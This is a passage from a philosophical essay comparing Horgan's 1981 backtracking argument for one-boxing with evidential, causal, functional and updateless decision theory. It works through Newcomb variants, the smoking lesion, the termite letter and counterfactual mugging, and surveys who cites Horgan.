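Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. This would be true even if you knew your own motives perfectly, so the tickle defence does not change EDT's recommendation. FDT recommends refusing, because what you would do affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites. Being a payer only makes you lose $1,000 when your house is sound.

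FDT parts company with both rivals when the boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see both full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what her function returns for the input "both full", and assumes that she would take both if the large box were empty:

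EU(one box on seeing both full) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

EU(both boxes on seeing both full) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. In the hypothetical where she takes both, she would probably have seen an empty box.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, which many people judge differently. A driver will rescue you from the desert only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. By then, paying gains you nothing, yet many people think you should pay.

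### Supposing that a function returns something else

All of these FDT calculations involve a logically impossible supposition. If the decision function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Lewis's method doesn't help, because there is no possible world in which the function returns anything else. FDT therefore needs logical counterfactuals, also called counterpossibles, which are conditionals about what would be true if something impossible were true.

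Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?", which is at least possible. But the predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her real function as if it behaved like the substitute, which again requires supposing something impossible.

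Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her function returned something else, and people seem able to answer these. In the meantime, the theory takes the graph of dependences as given. CDT also takes its causal graph as given, but Pearl had explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a similar method for subjunctive dependence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

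The comparison with mathematicians offers only partial support. Someone who does not know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as possible. But the FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is supposed to be nearly certain that her function returns "one box", and she still has to say what would happen if it returned "both boxes", which is more like asking what would be true if a proven theorem were false.

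Schwarz had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT in fact returns "one box", this reasoning makes both "if it returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" and "if it returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full" true.

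He also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic and also of something they rule out. He asks how much else changes under the supposition, such as whether FDT would still return the same answers for other problems if it returned something different for one. He does not see why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary contingent claim.

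Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, answered the point about coherence in comments below a later critique by William MacAskill. He cited logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything one's beliefs entail. But he conceded that it had so far yielded something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals FDT needs. He called the remaining difficulty grave, and argued that CDT must eventually face it too, because an agent might live in a world that is itself a mathematical structure.

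Demski also pointed out that UDT is well defined for one-player games with chance moves, where a policy is a strategy and the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff. This definition covers the counterfactual mugging, since the problem specifies how Omega's forecast varies with the policy, but it does not help an agent who has to discover for herself what varies with her decision.

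### Which predictors run your algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that without an account of these counterfactuals FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note". A predictor might forecast your choice without modelling your reasoning. For example, it might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to treat the link as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works. Demski's comments suggest that taking both may be right against such a crude predictor. That position is coherent, but it means the predictor's record alone does not justify taking one box.

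MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if its meaning is reversed on the foreign one. He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, so even part of the US economy might be running the same algorithm as you.

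*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, restates these objections and answers an obvious reply. The reply is to replace the impossible supposition with the question of how much you would expect to get if you learned that your algorithm returns "one box". But suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that makes people take both boxes. Learning that your algorithm returns "one box" would be evidence that you lack the gene, so the revised theory would still recommend taking one box. It would be a version of EDT without updating, and it would also recommend against smoking in the lesion problem.

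A reply from July 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, accepts that FDT as formulated relies on counterpossibles and an undefined idea of sameness, and tries to do without both. Its agent starts with CDT's recommendation. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators do. For each match, she works out the best policy assuming the matching process will follow it too, and allows for the chance that the match is not genuine. She departs from CDT only if she expects to do better by following such a policy. She takes one box against a predictor who simulates her, but takes both against one who checks her genes, and she smokes in the lesion problem. A match with the economy would matter only if she could find and use it.

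This gives the agent a practical way to decide what should vary with her choice, and ordinary testing can inform it. It does not explain why those things should vary, because it assumes that a matching process will follow her policy, which logical counterfactuals were meant to explain.

### Good policies with bad outcomes

Even a complete account of logical counterfactuals would not satisfy critics who reject FDT's recommendations. MacAskill's main example is a choice between two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right, and she wrote a note explaining this. If she had predicted Left, there would have been no bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your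 choice.

FDT recommends Left. Taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy to choose in advance unless you consider such a death worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, and that any acceptable theory must respect this. Schwarz argues similarly that if paying a blackmailer $1 will save you from ruin, it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay seldom receive threats, because you have already received one.

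Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. The cases differ in an important way, because the gambler cannot withdraw the stake after losing, while the person facing the bomb can still take Right. Another commenter observed that the answer depends on what the simulated chooser saw. If it saw no bomb, "take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb" is the better policy, and under UDT, too, you should take Right.

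Defenders also say that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz grants that they may do better over a lifetime, partly because they face fewer threats, but notes that anyone facing a threat does better by following CDT. He adds a case in which he thinks FDT does worse even over a lifetime. In this case, having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, so it recommends having them. A commenter on his post objected that if every generation must match the last, the chain of ancestors could never have started. Schwarz replied that he had meant the match to be only probable.

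MacAskill would evaluate acts and dispositions separately. He thinks it can be rational to become someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) comes close to this view starting from FDT. It presents FDT's recommendations as the result of a general commitment, made in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to their earlier self, and need not believe that the act is rational in the ordinary sense. The post treats the choice of counterfactuals as a separate question, which an agent must still answer before knowing which commitments would have been good.

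## Where Horgan and the later theories agree and differ, and who cites him (2008 to 2026)

Some defenders of FDT now treat the choice of counterfactuals as separate from the theory, but for Horgan in 1981 that choice was the whole question. His answer and FDT's give the same expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different recommendations in other cases.

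### Common ground

Horgan, Wei Dai, and Yudkowsky and Soares all let the forecast vary with the option being considered, without claiming that the choice causes the forecast. The LessWrong post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* offers a defence that all of them could use. It argues that only one of the options we consider will be real, so we have to construct the others. We may alter the past when we construct them, but within each hypothetical, causes still come before their effects.

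The post also argues that we should alter the past, because otherwise we imagine an agent who was set to go left and then "magically" goes right. This will not persuade a follower of Lewis, because Lewis was willing to accept that small miracle. Avoiding every miracle in a deterministic world would also mean changing the past all the way back. Horgan needed much less than that, since the past of his closest world, as Craig describes it, differs from ours only slightly, just enough to keep the predictor accurate.

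Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the dominance argument much as Horgan did. Horgan said in 1981 that its premise, that taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more either way, is true only on the standard reading. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. If we hold fixed the match between act and forecast, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. If we use EDT's conditional probabilities, even refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test between theories, which generalises Horgan's objection.

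### A different past or a different output

In Horgan's 1981 account, the chooser imagines a possible world in which the past forecast was different. An FDT agent imagines that a mathematical function returns a different output. The contrast is clearest when the other party is not a predictor, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing.

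Suppose the twins live in different galaxies and share no history. Horgan's argument extends naturally to this case. You are confident that your choices match, so you ignore the worlds where they differ, and you cooperate. But the world where you choose differently must then depart from ours in two unconnected places, and your confidence in the match is the only reason to change both. FDT makes one change, to the output of the function that both twins compute, and both acts follow from it.

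In return, Horgan avoids impossible suppositions, because there is a possible world in which the agent takes the other option and the predictor foresaw it. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function, because the forecast would no longer match the imagined act. That problem arises if she imagines changing functions after the predictor has examined her. On a backtracking reading, she can imagine that she had the other function all along and that the predictor examined that one.

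This way out requires the chooser to know which other differences to include, since someone who had always decided differently might also have had different genes or a different upbringing. Horgan's 1981 argument supplies only one test, whether she is confident of a match. FDT's supposition is stranger but more selective, because it changes the output of one function and whatever depends on that output. How well it selects depends on the quality of its account of dependence, though, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which Soares co-wrote, concedes that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of both logical counterfactuals and "algorithmic similarity".

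### Confidence in the predictor or a model of the agent

Horgan lets the forecast vary with the choice because the chooser is confident that the forecast is right, whereas FDT does so because the predictor has modelled the chooser's reasoning. The two can therefore give different advice when a predictor is accurate for a cruder reason, as in MacAskill's example of one who predicts from nationality alone. If the predictor's record still makes you confident that it has predicted your own choice correctly, Horgan's argument supports taking one box, while FDT seems to support taking both. MacAskill's complaint that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works thus counts in Horgan's favour.

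FDT's justification has its own advantage because it explains why the prediction should still match your choice if you had chosen differently. If the predictor followed your reasoning, different reasoning would have led to a different prediction. A good record alone doesn't show whether the predictor would have been right had you chosen otherwise, and two-boxers make this objection to Horgan.

The two sides also disagree about who has power over the outcome. In the argument that thiagovscoelho quotes from the 1985 essay, the chooser has the power to get the million by taking one box. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares denies that he personally controls the past. He thinks his decision procedure controls what follows wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model. On his account, the box is full because "The Algorithm one-boxes", and he is a person built around that algorithm.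 This avoids Horgan's contested step from what the chooser knows to what she has the power to do. But it attributes the power to something abstract, and a critic can ask why that should matter to the person choosing.

### Horgan's argument in three other cases

The verdicts below come from applying Horgan's argument to cases that later writers used to test FDT. Horgan did not take these positions himself.

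In the smoking lesion problem, Horgan can avoid wrongly advising the chooser not to smoke if she knows how much she likes smoking, as he could in Nozick's case of the inherited disease. She has no act-independent knowledge that smoking and cancer will go together in her own case, so the argument for refraining does not apply, and she smokes.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, though, she does not know her own tastes. They show that renaming alone turns EDT's model of Newcomb's problem into its model of this one: the predisposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, the forecast becomes cancer, and an empty box becomes death. Horgan's argument still works after the same renaming. Whichever she expects to do, the chooser is 99% confident that she will either smoke and get cancer or refrain and stay healthy. She sets aside the other combinations and refrains, which has an expected value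 of $990,000, against $11,000 for smoking.

Horgan could reply that the statistics do not apply to the agent deciding whether to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on EDT's behalf that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The same would hold in a population that followed Horgan. The correlation must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, which is a reason to doubt that it applies to her. This is a good reply, but it preserves the verdict by rejecting the details of the case.

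The termite letter rules out this escape. Whatever the homeowner expects to do, she knows that either she will pay and has no termites, or she will refuse and has them. If she reasons from this alone, as Horgan's argument recommends, she pays the $1,000. His 1981 ranking puts the predictor's accuracy first, so if she were to do the opposite of what she will in fact do, either the infestation would have been different or the letter would not have arrived. She is holding the letter, so by Horgan's standard she should ignore worlds in which it never came. Under FDT, she refuses. An FDT agent with termites reasons that if she had paid, she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

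In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see the million. Horgan's approach gives her a reason to take one box only if holding the predictor's accuracy fixed takes priority over holding fixed what she sees. In that case, the large box would have been empty had she taken both. Craig accepts a conclusion of this kind when the predictor is God.

Horgan ranks accuracy so highly because the chooser is nearly certain that the predictor has not erred, but here that reason supports ranking the money she can see above accuracy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she should be more certain that the money is there than that the forecast is correct. By that standard, she should rule out worlds with an empty box before worlds where the predictor errs. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so she should take both.

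In the limit case, she is certain that the forecast is correct and that the million is in the box. It follows that she will take one box, so there is no possible world left in which she takes both. She then can't use the argument to decide, because it requires an outcome for each act and taking both boxes no longer has one.

In the counterfactual mugging, Omega's coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to hand over $100. If you were to refuse, Omega would have predicted refusal, but the coin would still have landed tails. The prediction affects your winnings only on heads, so on the backtracking reading you lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing, and you refuse.

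UDT recommends paying because it still counts the $10,000 you would have received on heads. No reading of the counterfactuals is enough to justify counting that money. Horgan's argument even works against counting it, since his chooser narrows the options by discarding worlds she is confident are not actual, while a UDT agent keeps them.

| | Horgan's argument | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | One box |
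| Smoking lesion, tastes known | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Smoking lesion, tastes unknown | Refrain | Refrain | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, both full, 99% predictor | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Horgan himself gave only the first verdict in his column. If the others are right, his argument agrees with EDT in every row, and with FDT only where EDT does too. A defender could change this pattern by adding a rule about which past facts may vary. Letting the forecast vary, but not the lesion or the termites, would give FDT's verdicts on smoking and the letter. But such a rule doesn't follow from confidence in a match, and stating one would require something like FDT's distinction between a predictor and a lesion.

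### One side of a conflict or a general rule

Horgan eventually came to treat dominance as a genuine norm that conflicts with expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is no conflict, because the two-boxer's version of dominance merely restates CDT's way of imagining the options. Horgan's own position in 1981 was close to theirs.

By 2015 Horgan still chose one box, but he had come to give the standard reading some weight. He expected to collect his million and then regret not having taken both boxes. On his own backtracking reading, he would have had nothing to regret. An FDT agent has no such regret either, because when she imagines having taken both boxes, she imagines the opaque box empty. She would say that Horgan's regret comes from imagining a different act while holding the decision function fixed.

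Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, offer FDT as a rule for every decision and defend it by how well its followers do. They restrict their claim that it does best to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand and her beliefs are accurate. They admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems unfair to her, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. The claim is hard to test without a definition of fairness that excludes such cases.

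### Who cites Horgan

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky recommended *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 anthology edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden that contains both of Horgan's early papers. Horgan's 1981 paper is chapter 8, and "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" is chapter 12. The recommendation is weak evidence that Yudkowsky had read either paper. He described the book as including "Newcomb's original essay", evidently meaning Nozick's, and did not discuss its other chapters.

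One passage in the post does resemble Horgan. To weaken the two-boxer's commitment, Yudkowsky raised the stakes by imagining a daughter with a disease that is 90% fatal, a serum in the first box with a 20% chance of curing her, and perhaps another in the second with a 95% chance. Horgan's example of a condemned prisoner also raises the stakes, but this is an obvious response to someone who will give up a million dollars on principle, and two people could easily think of it independently.

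The post also explains that Yudkowsky came to the problem through his work on AI systems that could rewrite themselves, not through the meaning of counterfactuals. He noticed that a system built to take both boxes would change itself into one that takes one box if it expected to face the problem, and he wanted a theory that would not need the change. *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, a short post that recommends Marion Ledwig's dissertation, describes the same goal of avoiding precommitment and self-modification. A commenter there sketched the updateless idea in similar terms, as working out the best commitment for every possible situation in advance and then simply acting on it. None of this reasoning requires Lewis's two readings.

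Neither Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, nor the 2017 paper on FDT includes Horgan in its reference list. The 2010 paper does cite a different chapter of the 1985 anthology. The 2017 paper cites four works by Lewis, but not the 1979 paper on backtracking that Horgan built on. These omissions do not rule out influence, since an author can read a paper without citing it.

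Yudkowsky and Soares do name people with similar ideas: Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier, as well as Yudkowsky's own earlier work. They claim as their own contribution a single rule that gets good results without adjustments for each new problem. Two of the people they name come closer to FDT than Horgan does:

- Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) is their source for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although Gibbard and Harper had discussed such a case earlier. This is one of the cases where Horgan's argument and FDT part company.
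- Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), defended one-boxing within causal decision theory. He used "reflexive" models, which include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the agent's act. FDT also looks behind the act to what produces it, but it puts a mathematical function there instead of a mental state, and so needs logical counterfactuals where Spohn can rely on causes.

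Later online discussions often address topics close to Horgan's without mentioning him. *Decision theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post, connected Yudkowsky's counterfactuals with an older philosophical problem, but traced that problem to Nelson Goodman's work in the 1950s. *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* defends hypotheticals in which the past is different, a position closer to Horgan's 1981 view than FDT is, but does not name him either. thiagovscoelho's 2025 post discusses both Horgan and LessWrong, but as rivals. It quotes SilasBarta's 2011 forum post, which says that you would not be in the position of having a full second box "unless you would forgo the contents of Box #1". This ties the state of the box to what you would do, much as a backtracking counterfactual does. thiagovscoelho dismisses SilasBarta's statement as too vague and praises Horgan's account as the best available.

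Philosophers still cite Horgan in the literature on one-boxing. *The philosopher's paradox*, an article in *Theoria*, lists his 1981 paper among the defences of taking one box, along with work by Michael Dummett, Huw Price and Spohn. Of these, it identifies only Spohn's reasoning as directly relevant to its own argument.
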